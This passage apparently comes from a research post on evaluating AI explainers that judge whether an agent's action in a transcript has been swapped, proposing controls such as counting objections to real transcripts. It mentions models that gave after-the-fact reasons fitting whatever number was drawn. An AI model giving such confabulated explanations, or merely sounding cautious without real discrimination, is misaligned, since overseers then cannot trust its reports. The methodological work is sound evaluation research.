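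Shkolnikov's guessing games come close to this control, since the models gave reasons that fit whichever number the draw produced. But those models were explaining arbitrary choices. An agent's action usually has causes in the transcript, so an explainer has a better chance of noticing that something is wrong.

The experimenter should also count how often the explainer objects to the real transcripts. If it calls the action odd in 60 of 100 swapped transcripts and 55 of 100 real ones, it has learned to sound cautious but can't tell swapped transcripts from real ones.
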